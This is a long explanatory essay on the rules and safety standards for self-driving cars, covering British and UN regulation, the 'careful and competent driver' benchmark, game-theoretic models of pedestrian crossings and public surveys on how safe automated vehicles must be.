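The Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph, which rules out squeezing past. It permits them to cross a solid double white line to pass a cyclist only if the road is clear and the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less. A car that followed the Code would therefore stay behind the cyclist riding at 15 mph on a road with a double line, and the occupant would lose the two minutes.

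Much of the hierarchy is advisory. Tennant and colleagues explain that breaking a "must" rule is an offence, while a "should" rule is advice, although a court may treat a breach of it as evidence against the driver. The new duty towards pedestrians waiting at a side road is a "should" rule.

Road users may be slow to follow such advice. The Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, yet British drivers often flash them to invite someone to go first, or to make the car in front move over. The junction rule may not change behaviour even when drivers and pedestrians know it and approve of it. A pedestrian who doubts that the driver will stop stands well back from the kerb, so the driver concludes that she isn't about to cross and carries on, as happened before 2022.

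The Code is evidence only of what the government thinks drivers should do. Researchers could find out whether drivers now give way more often by comparing counts of how many gave way at the same junctions before and after the change.

### Two cars from two reasonable instructions

A self-driving car designed to obey the law will drive differently from one designed to drive as local people do, although both approaches seem to let a company avoid choosing between road users.

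In 2007, some students filmed themselves driving at exactly the 55 mph limit on Atlanta's ring motorway, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Custom there differed widely from the law, as people typically drove at 75 mph or faster. A long queue built up behind the students, and some drivers used the hard shoulder to get round them. The students drove side by side, so the film does not show what effect a single law-abiding car would have.

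On city streets, the written rules often give pedestrians more priority than drivers do. Millard-Ball (2016) writes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that in most places today, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. The pattern is familiar, though it doesn't hold at every crossing.

| Situation | Car that obeys the written rules | Car that drives as people there do |
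|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's ring motorway in 2007 | Drives at 55 mph | Drives at 75 mph or more |
| Pedestrian at an unmarked American crosswalk | Stops | Often keeps going |
| Letting another British driver go first | Doesn't flash its headlights | Flashes them |
| Another car waiting to join a roundabout | Takes its priority | May make room |

By custom, drivers can also show more courtesy than the law requires. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts, with one car in each pair trying to join while the other was already going round. They modelled each driver as caring about their own interests, courtesy, and being able to predict the other driver. They then estimated how much weight each driver gave to courtesy, which they defined as disturbing the other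 driver's plans as little as possible. Drivers showed great courtesy, even to people who did not have the right of way.

In the researchers' simulations, a purely courteous car sped up to leave more room behind it if it reached the junction ahead of the other car, and braked if it was behind. It kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 for a purely selfish one, and the encounter ended sooner, after 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. So the courteous car was better for both drivers, at least when the other one simply reacted to it.

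Wang and colleagues also found that preferences vary significantly between cultures. That claim needs more evidence, since 193 of the pairs came from two American roundabouts and 26 from a single German one, whose layout could explain the difference. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives another example of local custom, a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through the traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. The residents know what the drivers will do, and that knowledge would be less useful if a fleet of self-driving cars drove there as it does in Phoenix.

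Neither telling a car to obey the law nor telling it to copy local custom is neutral. At a crosswalk, obeying the law favors the pedestrian over the occupant, and copying custom does the opposite. Copying custom also reproduces the worst of local driving, including the tendency to yield less to Black pedestrians that Himmelreich pointed out. A company could have its cars follow the law at crosswalks and custom on motorways, but it would then be making the choice itself again.

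### What happens when someone writes the customs down

In a 2015 survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88% agreed that there are unwritten rules of the road. An engineer at a self-driving car company asked Tennant and colleagues how one could formalize "all the unwritten rules of the road". He thought that the law itself was incomplete, and that if his company came up with good rules, the law could change to match them.

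Tennant and colleagues describe human driving as governed by the laws of physics, legal rules about what people must do, advice about what they should do, and norms about what they tend to do. Drivers, the police and the courts deal with conflicts between these layers as they come up. They predict that software will flatten the layers into one set of instructions, harden rules that are now soft, and standardize driving that now differs from place to place.

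Software can enforce a speed limit more strictly than the police do in practice. The British police tolerate some speeding and use their discretion about whom to prosecute, so they will probably take no action against a driver who does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. A car whose software caps it at 30 cannot go faster, whatever the reason for the hurry.

Hardening the rules of the road has advantages. For the first time, authorities could enforce an exact minimum distance for passing a cyclist. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that devices eliminating almost all speeding could halve fatal accidents in Britain. Soft rules often benefit the stronger party, which in traffic is usually the driver. But cyclists bend rules too, sometimes because they see the road layout as unfair to them, and a street designed around strict software might have less room for cyclists.

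According to the paper, the greater danger is that companies will ask everyone else to behave in ways that are easier for software to handle. Its history of roads offers a precedent, since the arrival of the car led to new rules for pedestrians. Mobileye, a driving technology company, developed a mathematical model of safe driving, and one of the model's promoters suggested that its principles might eventually bind human drivers too. If that happened, the model could be used in a dispute over a crash as evidence against a person who drove outside the company's parameters.

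Tennant and colleagues support their argument with history and interviews, but they do not measure how self-driving cars have affected any street. The prediction about hardening fits some systems better than others. Software that learns from human driving may pick up soft, unwritten customs, though a final check against the traffic laws would harden some of them.

Bin-Nun and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Should Autonomous Vehicles Drive?* that writing down how automated vehicles should behave could either entrench the present ranking of road users or reset it. If designers program cars to treat pedestrians as human drivers do now, they turn current custom into a formal requirement. They could instead start from something like the hierarchy of road users in Britain's Highway Code, and the cars could then put pedestrians first even on streets where human drivers do not.

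Even a company that only wants its cars to obey the law leaves some decisions about how they drive to whoever turns the law into software. Suppose the law requires a car to yield to a pedestrian who is "close enough to be in danger", and two teams of engineers code this rule separately. One team counts a pedestrian as in danger if she will reach the car's path within three seconds, and the other if she is within three metres of it. The two versions nearly agree for someone walking at 1.2 metres per second, because she covers 3.6 metres in three seconds.

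The two cars respond differently to people who move at other speeds. A child running at 3 metres per second from 6 metres away will arrive in two seconds. The first car yields to the child, and the second does not. A disabled pedestrian who walks at 0.6 metres per second and is 2.5 metres away will take just over four seconds. The second car yields to her, and the first does not. Each team could defend its reading of the words, but each unintentionally wrote a specification that favours one of these groups over the other.

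### The crossing game

Pedestrians may change their behavior once they learn how a car behaves. Adam Millard-Ball used the game of chicken to examine this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian can step out or wait, and the car can keep going or yield.

The payoffs below are invented, with one unit equal to the loss from a short delay. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell and the car's second.

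| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | −1,000, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian waits and the car goes, or she steps out and the car yields. Which outcome people settle into depends on what each expects of the other.

Let *q* be the chance, as the pedestrian sees it, that the car will fail to yield if she steps out. Waiting costs her 1 for certain and stepping out costs her 1,000*q* on average, so she steps out only if

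$$1000\,q < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{1}{1000}$$

If a pedestrian counts being hit as a loss of 1,000, and one human driver in 100 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, her average loss from stepping out is 10. She therefore waits, even if the law gives her priority. If a self-driving car fails to yield only once in 100,000 times, her average loss is 0.01, so she crosses. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports the same pattern in Millard-Ball's own model, where the pedestrian yielded to the conventional car and asserted her right to cross in front of the automated one.

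The reversal doesn't depend on the car giving more weight to the pedestrian's safety than a human driver would. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) treats the encounter as a sequence of moves and solves it backwards from the last one. With the payoffs above, once the pedestrian is in the road, a car that yields loses 1 and a car that keeps going loses 100. A sober and attentive human driver would also stop, but the pedestrian can't be sure that the driver is sober and attentive.

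The pedestrian also has to know whether the approaching car drives itself. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports this as one of Millard-Ball's own caveats. With the invented numbers, a pedestrian who could not tell self-driving cars from others would start stepping out only when about 90% of cars drove themselves. If she can recognize a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof, she can take advantage of the first one she meets.

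The delays add up for the occupant. A mile at 20 mph takes three minutes. If 20 people step out and each delays the car by ten seconds, the same mile takes six minutes and twenty seconds. Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where cars can hardly move and children play basketball on residential streets, much as they played in the roadway before motordom's campaign.

He sees two ways for planners to respond. They could remove crosswalks, build fences and punish jaywalkers more strictly, which would repeat the history of the 1920s. Or they could give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of busy districts. Either response is possible with the same cautious car, so the car's software does not determine who gets the street.

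Engineers have looked for an alternative to a car that always yields. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car that meets a pedestrian or another vehicle where no sign gives either priority. The two approach in small steps, and at each step both choose whether to continue or slow down. If position is the only way to signal intent, the best strategy for each side includes some chance of a collision. If a car never took that risk, anyone who knew this could make it yield every time.

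In the simpler game in the table, neither side gains by changing its own behaviour when the car keeps going once in 1,000 encounters and the pedestrian steps out once in 100. Both would happen together, causing a collision, once in 100,000 encounters. A company whose fleet had 200,000 encounters should therefore expect to hit two people.

If the company announced its policy, its cars might hit fewer pedestrians, because those who knew about the threat would wait. The danger would then fall mostly on people who did not know about the policy or could not act on it, such as small children. It is hard to see how the company could justify that to the children's parents, even if the policy improved traffic flow.

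A milder threat would be easier to defend. The car could roll forward and come uncomfortably close, which frightens the pedestrian without hitting her. If she counts that as a loss of 5 on the scale above, the car has to keep rolling in just over one encounter in five to make waiting her better choice. Because the penalty is less severe, the car has to impose it far more often.

Researchers have begun to test how people play. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes laboratory experiments in which pedestrians played the step-by-step game. Camara and colleagues fitted one number to the results, the ratio of the value of avoiding a collision to the value of saving time. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) report what they describe as the first demonstration with a real automated vehicle and human subjects.

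The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, but it implied that they placed a surprisingly low value, measured in time, on avoiding a collision. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also trying to keep the car out of their personal space, which matters less to them than avoiding being hit. Another possible explanation is that participants had less to fear than someone on a public road because they trusted the researchers not to let a car injure them. A company therefore can't use the result to work out how assertively its cars would have to drive to make real pedestrians wait.

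## The careful human driver as the standard

Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands and at the United Nations describe a good human driver and require the software to be at least as safe as that driver. They chose this standard because a car that copied every local habit would be dangerous, and the written rules leave some questions open that someone would still have to settle.

Using the careful human driver as the standard has practical attractions. British law already expects people to drive competently and carefully, and the government argued in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2022) that self-driving cars should too. Other road users also know roughly what a good driver will do. Writing as an adviser to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, Vroegop argued in *Towards Autonomous Driving* (2024) that automated behaviour must be recognisable, understandable and predictable.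 Good drivers also balance a cyclist's safety against their own hurry every day, so a regulator who uses them as the standard does not have to specify that balance.

The engineers still have to, though, and what they write depends on which human driver the regulator has in mind.

### Which human driver?

Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car. The distance the car needs to stop is

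$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before it starts to brake and *a* is how hard it brakes, here 7 metres per second squared. The speeds and reaction times below are invented.

| Driver | Speed | Time before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 30 mph | 2 seconds | Hits the child at 30 mph |
| Attentive | 30 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at about 9 mph |
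| Attentive, and slowed down on seeing children on the pavement | 20 mph | 1 second | Stops with about 10 metres to spare |
| Software | 30 mph | 0.2 seconds | Stops with about 9 metres to spare |

The average driver is a mixture of the first three rows. An unimpaired driver, who isn't drunk, tired or distracted, avoids the first row but may still hit the child. So may a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault. Perhaps nobody would blame her, because she kept to the limit and the child ran out. A standard based on fault gives the least protection to people who break the rules of the road, as small children often do.

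The careful and competent driver, as most people would picture her, is in the third row, because she slowed down before anything had happened.

Some developers prefer to talk about an ideal driver. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) mentions one operator that compares its software with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. But a driver could have both qualities and still be in the second row. A company that claims to match an ideal driver should therefore explain how fast that driver would have been going when the child appeared.

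### From three options to the 2024 Act

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They consulted on three possible safety standards. A self-driving car would have to be either as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. According to the Department for Transport, everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on anything more specific. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the law should require a minister to publish a standard.

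The government proposed the first option later that year, and 56% of respondents supported it while 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard and others doubted that the cars could drive as well as a careful person, so the 39% probably includes people with opposite objections.

The gap between a careful driver and an average one can be large even if most drivers are careful. Take 100 people who all drive the same distance. Ninety are careful and crash once every million miles. The other ten are often drunk, tired or on the phone, and crash 11 times every million miles. The average is

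$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 11}{100} = 2$$

crashes per million miles. If cars as safe as the careful 90 replaced all 100 drivers, they would halve the number of crashes, although nine drivers in ten were already that good. The government relies on the same reasoning when it describes careful and competent as a higher standard than average.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its designers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport must publish a Statement of Safety Principles for judging this. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

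A fleet of robotaxis could drive carefully without reducing the total number of crashes. If it attracted enough passengers away from trains, there would be more cars on the road and perhaps more crashes.

### Six workshops in three places

Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned research on what people understand by "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) reports six workshops with 84 people. The researchers held two in Leicester, a large city, two in Stirling, a much smaller one, and two for people from around Acle, a village in rural Norfolk. One workshop in each pair was for drivers and the other for non-drivers.

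They did not recruit a random sample of the population, and they warn that the findings cannot show what most people in the country think. Non-drivers from the villages were the hardest to recruit because the venue was in Norwich and they had to get there. Only 11 came, compared with 14 or 15 in every other group. (How to choose whom to consult is a separate problem.)

Participants first talked about using the roads, then watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. After an introduction to the standard, they sorted driving scenarios, discussed a trip to hospital and ranked kinds of evidence that might convince them a vehicle was safe. They also filled in a survey in the week before the workshop and another in the week after.

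When the researchers asked what makes a driver careful and competent, both drivers and non-drivers mentioned anticipating hazards, following the rules and showing consideration for others. Drivers put more emphasis on being predictable and adaptable, while non-drivers more often wanted the driver to be calm and attentive. Some non-drivers seemed to draw on their own bad experiences, saying that a good driver keeps away from the pavement, parks without mounting it and doesn't shout at pedestrians.

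Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add a third word, "considerate", as in letting people out at junctions. Drivers in Stirling wanted the standard to mention experience. Several people used words such as "common sense" and "intuition", which are of little help to an engineer but may describe what these people value most in a driver.

Participants found it harder to agree on how high the standard was. One person thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the top 5%. Most of the drivers thought that most people on British roads already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. Participants generally knew little about how many people are killed or seriously injured on the roads, and the figures mostly confirmed their existing views. Those who trusted drivers thought the number was small for the amount of driving,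 while those who didn't thought it was large.

Even so, support for the standard rose sharply. Before the workshops, 38% of participants considered it a reasonable way to judge the safety of automated vehicles, and 45% weren't sure. Afterwards, 73% considered it reasonable. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both people and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

Between the two surveys, however, the facilitators had shown participants a graph of driving quality that placed careful and competent driving well above average, as a "golden standard". The researchers conclude that people accepted the phrase only once they understood it this way, and recommend making clear that it means the standard of "the very best drivers". The draft principles call for comparisons with a broader group, British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. In the invented population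 of 100, that could be 90 people. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of support for the government's draft, because many of those people may have been agreeing to a stricter standard.

Participants also rarely excused the crashes they discussed, and tended to think that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed, arguing that people don't ban every human driver who has an accident and that machines deserve similar leniency.

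In the last survey, 84 people chose the one kind of information they would trust most as evidence that a vehicle was safe. Independent certification or audits were chosen by 35 people, and figures on real collisions and injuries by 16. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. People may accept that comparison as a definition of safety, but they want someone other than the manufacturer to check whether a car meets it. No participant suggested that companies should set the standard.

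### How the answers became ten principles

The Department for Transport had also asked for written evidence between June and September 2025. Respondents named much the same things as the workshop participants, including smooth driving without harsh braking, spotting hazards early, understanding hand signals and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. Officials sorted the answers from both exercises into five themes, drafted at least one principle for each, and then added principles for matters the themes did not cover. They do not match every principle to a theme, but the connections are fairly clear.

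| Theme or other source | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Vehicle control | 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively |
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| Interaction with other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 7. Interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk; 8. Interact safely with emergency services |
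| Adaptability to road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Matters specific to automated vehicles | 9. Drive autonomously only within design limits; 10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle operates |
| Fairness between road users | 6. Improve road safety for all |

The government consulted on the draft until 9 September 2026, so the final wording may differ.

The draft settles some disagreements that the workshops had left open. Rural drivers wanted automated vehicles to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, to recognise a flash of the headlights, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to follow the Highway Code very closely, and to break the law only to avoid an accident. Principle 1 matches the non-drivers' position. It includes complying with road markings, so the car at the double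 line should stay behind the cyclist.

None of the ten principles mentions delay. A human driver who crawls along an empty road is not driving well, and some workshop participants agreed. One respondent to the call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around an automated car that was too cautious. The draft protects the cyclist's safety but gives a company no reason to count the two minutes that the occupant, and the people queueing behind, lose by following the cyclist. This may not matter much in practice, because companies have commercial reasons to get their passengers there on time, but the draft still leaves it to them to consider everyone's time.

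Principle 6, on how safety is shared out, would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a fleet cuts injuries to people in cars from 100 a year to 40, while injuries to cyclists rise from 10 to 12. Total injuries fall by more than half, so the fleet would satisfy the Act's requirement that roads become safer overall, even though injuries to cyclists rise by 20%. The words "for all" in the principle's title suggest that the fleet would fail the principle, but the company could argue that it passes because the increase is not "disproportionate".

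Officials left out some requests because they plan to deal with them elsewhere in the regulations. One was that cars should be able to explain their decisions, which non-drivers in Leicester had wanted them to do for passengers. Others concerned cyber security, passengers' wellbeing and sharing what companies learn from incidents.

### The same driver at the United Nations

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. One of them, Regulation No. 185, uses nearly the same standard as Britain, with "careful" and "competent" in reverse order. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, according to *UN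 automated driving regulation* by the law firm Shoosmiths.

The regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, roughly a month after the vote.

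Manufacturers will have to show that they manage safety properly, make a structured argument that the car is safe, and monitor it on the road. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible for technology that changes every few months, but it also gives manufacturers a large part in deciding what a competent and careful driver would do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in May under which each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this concept. A manufacturer could model a reference driver and compare the car with it, or list the behaviours the car should show.

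The British workshop participants would probably have been uneasy about this, since they did not want companies to judge their own work. An authority still reviews the manufacturer's explanation before approving the car. But two manufacturers could give different but equally well-argued accounts of how a careful person passes a cyclist, and an official might have no good reason to reject either.

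In May 2026 a representative of the group Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road users" should include animals. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting agreed to return to the question in July. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so drivers of every kind will have to notice a deer, but this doesn't settle whether the deer has any claim of its own.

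### Examiners and roadmanship

Dutch officials have come closest to finding an actual person who fits the description of a competent and careful human driver. They faced the problem early because that phrase already appeared in European rules for automated lane keeping, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) describes how the research organisation worked with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, on what the phrase meant and how to measure it.

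According to the Department for Transport, RDW's standard is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for examiners at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors then compare the car with standards for human driving in several categories. The CBR has also considered a licence for self-driving cars that would require the car itself to take an exam. René Claesen, a manager at the CBR, explains in AutoRAI's *CBR denkt na over S-rijbewijs voor autonome auto's* that the exam would cover what examiners already check in human candidates.

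Britain is moving in the same direction. Its driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into competencies for automated vehicles, which they will apply first to commercial pilot schemes. Some members of the public had suggested something similar. A driving instructor of 22 years told the Leicester workshop that the cars should drive as well as an experienced instructor, and others liked the suggestion of an advanced driving test.

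The great advantage of the Dutch benchmark is that it refers to real drivers, people who apply to become driving examiners. Researchers could ask 50 of them to drive a route, measure how much room they leave when they pass a cyclist, and compare the car with the results. This would also show where good drivers disagree, but not whether they are right. These applicants have spent a lot of time behind a wheel, and their idea of a comfortable gap may differ from a cyclist's.

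RAND, an American research institute, suggested "roadmanship" in 2018 as a way to judge automated vehicles before there is enough crash data. The idea is roughly that a car should avoid creating hazards and respond well to the hazards that others create. A car with good roadmanship doesn't cut in front of a truck, even if the truck has room to brake, and it slows for a child who has no right to be in the road. The concept does not require the car to resemble a human driver. That makes it easier to apply to a machine with unusual abilities, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as a hazard, including whether a pass that frightens a cyclist without injuring them does.

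### Should the car behave like a careful driver or just avoid crashes?

The software in the table near the start of this section passes children on the pavement at 30 mph. If a child runs out, it stops about as far short of her as the careful driver who had slowed to 20 mph. Someone who counted only collisions would find no fault with the software, but a driving examiner would mark it down for failing to slow.

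British officials have judged automated driving both by the collisions it avoids and by how it behaves. One requirement in *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* is that the system should avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. The software meets that test at 30 mph. The 2026 draft relies on behaviour. Under Principle 3, the system should respond proactively to hazards, which suggests that the car should slow down.

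There is a good case for making the car slow down. The children's parents cannot see how quickly the software reacts. The calculation also assumes the sensors detect the child at once, and a lower speed helps if they don't. Non-drivers in Stirling thought automated cars should go slower than people do, because they found the cars hard to predict. But machines could be safe in ways that careful people can't be, and forcing them to drive like people wastes some of that ability. Rural drivers in the workshops wondered whether the stopping distances in the Highway Code should be reviewed for this reason.

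A regulator who prefers to count injuries also has a practical difficulty, which is that serious injuries are rare. If a fleet injures someone seriously at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without doing so is about

$$e^{-rn}$$

A self-driving system needs to drive about 3/*r* miles without causing a serious injury before we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious injuries per mile is below *r*. If careful drivers cause one serious injury in every 10 million miles, the system would need to drive 30 million miles to show that its rate is lower. A British pilot scheme with 50 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to cover that distance. The Department for Transport gives the shortage of data as one of its reasons for not setting a numerical target. Police records of collisions are also unreliable in some areas, and injury figures arrive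 after the minister has had to decide.

The department does cite results from America. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo was studying its own cars, although the research was peer reviewed. The figures compare the cars with human drivers in general, so they don't show on their own whether the cars meet the British standard of a careful driver. A fleet with 85% fewer serious crashes than the average driver would be much safer than careful drivers if they have half as many as average, but less safe if they have 90% fewer.

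A reasonable compromise is to authorise a car based on its behaviour, then check on it using the injuries it causes. The Act already requires the minister to report every year on how the fleet is performing. If a fleet behaved well in tests but still hurt more people than careful drivers do, the list of behaviours would be wrong and officials should change it.

### A vague phrase

According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), careful and competent driving is the legal benchmark for judging whether a person drives safely, and courts manage to apply it. The standard is vague, as are plenty of useful legal standards. One workshop participant called it "quite woolly", and a driver in Stirling complained that there were 15 different opinions about what it meant.

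Courts have an easier job in one respect, because they judge a single incident after it has happened, knowing the weather, the traffic and the driver's explanation. An engineer has to choose in advance how the car will pass every cyclist it meets. She can get some help from more specific sources, such as the Highway Code's advice to leave at least 1.5 metres. The principles themselves specify only that cars should keep "safe margins" and be considerate. Worked examples could make them more useful, and the workshop researchers recommend illustrating the standard with common manoeuvres as well as difficult ones. Examples are harder to write than principles, probably because each one would settle a small dispute about whose interests come first.

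### Mistakes that people don't make

An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume she has many abilities that the test didn't check. If she recognises pedestrians and cyclists, for example, she will also recognise a man in a chicken costume. Examiners don't test for this because people who can see well enough to drive hardly ever get it wrong. The same assumption is unsafe for software, which might handle an hour of city traffic faultlessly and then misread something that a four-year-old would understand. A driving test designed for people is therefore least reliable for the abilities in which software differs most from people.

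Workshop participants worried about some of these differences, asking what would happen if the software became corrupted, the connection dropped or the sensors got dirty. Comparing the car with a careful human driver cannot address these failures, because a human has no software that could be corrupted. The Department for Transport accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, particularly among human drivers, and that it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. Principle 9 deals with part of the problem by requiring a car to recognise its limits and to have a way of responding when it might exceed them. The UN rules deal with more of it through testing in simulation and monitoring on the road.

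Some respondents wanted a standard higher than careful and competent from the start. The government replied that nobody had defined one, that many of the behaviours people suggested for it were consistent with those suggested for the lower standard, and that extra requirements would delay cars that might save lives. The first two points are stronger than the third, which assumes that the cars will be as safe as the government hopes. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, offers a compromise in its comments on draft European rules. It welcomes the comparison with competent and careful driving but wants regulators to review the minimum periodically and make it stricter over time.

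## Where passengers, pedestrians and cyclists want different things

British law will require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Many people say they would want it to be safer than that before they rode in it or accepted its risks. They also disagree about how it should drive, partly because passengers, pedestrians and cyclists have different things to gain and lose.

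### How much safer than a person?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept each of a series of road risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. About half answered for human drivers and the rest for self-driving cars. All lived in Tianjin, China, and Insurance Journal (2018) describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

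Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. For each kind of driver, the researchers fitted a curve in which the share of people who accept a risk, *A*, falls with the logarithm of its frequency, *f*:

$$A = a - b\,\log f$$

They then compared the risks that the same share of respondents would accept from human drivers and from self-driving cars. If half the respondents accept a certain frequency of deaths from human drivers, but only a quarter of that frequency from self-driving cars, they are in effect asking the cars to be four times as safe. The comparison showed that respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents also wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be about 100 times lower than today's road risk, which would make the cars roughly as safe as trains and airliners.

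In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio for fatal crashes was 5.5 there and 4.7 in China. The table shows how little risk people would accept from human drivers, in deaths per million people per year.

| Country | Actual road deaths | Deaths half would accept from human drivers | Deaths half would accept from self-driving cars |
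|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85 | 10 | 2.2 |
| China | 188 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Half of the respondents in South Korea would accept the risk from human drivers only if those drivers killed about an eighth as many people as they do now, yet people there use the roads every day. Respondents in China wanted roads in general to be about 90 times safer, and self-driving cars to be about four times safer than that. The researchers also counted "hard to accept" as a refusal, although people put up with many risks that they find hard to accept.

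*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found a smaller difference between the safety people demand of self-driving cars and of human drivers, in three American studies. The first asked 1,745 people how much safer than the average driver a taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving taxi and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. But people were choosy about human drivers too. In the third study, they wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

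More recent surveys suggest that people in Britain are less demanding. In December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use automated vehicles of various levels of safety. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 36.8% would use one as safe as a competent and careful driver, 56.5% one slightly safer, and about three-quarters one much safer. Only 3.7% would use one slightly less safe. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged.

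More than half of the British respondents would settle for "slightly safer", but only 11% of the Americans would settle for 10% safer, even though the British were comparing the car with a better driver. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers asked. The Americans had to pick an exact minimum on a scale from 0 to 100, and someone who has never thought about the question could easily pick a high number to be on the safe side. A regulator should therefore be wary of writing "four to five times as safe", or any other survey figure, into a rule.

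### Why people ask for more

One proposed cause is that people overestimate how well they drive. In the first American study, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is 10% safer than average. The higher people rated their own driving, the more safety they demanded from the car.

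Most drivers can be right to think they are safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers can pull the average down. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so at least half of them placed themselves in the safest quarter of drivers, which cannot be true of half of all drivers.

But overconfidence does not seem to explain why people demand more of machines. In their third study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. These participants rated their own driving about 12 points lower than the others did and demanded less of a human taxi driver, but their demands on a self-driving taxi were nearly the same as the others'.

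Trust is a more promising explanation. In the paper that extended the Tianjin survey to South Korea, Liu and colleagues also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Some imagined a human driver and others a self-driving car, each described as exactly as safe as the average driver. The students accepted less risk from the self-driving car, which the researchers attributed to lower trust rather than greater fear. This could be prejudice against machines, or some students may have doubted that the car was as safe as the researchers said, since they had probably taken many taxis but no self-driving ones.

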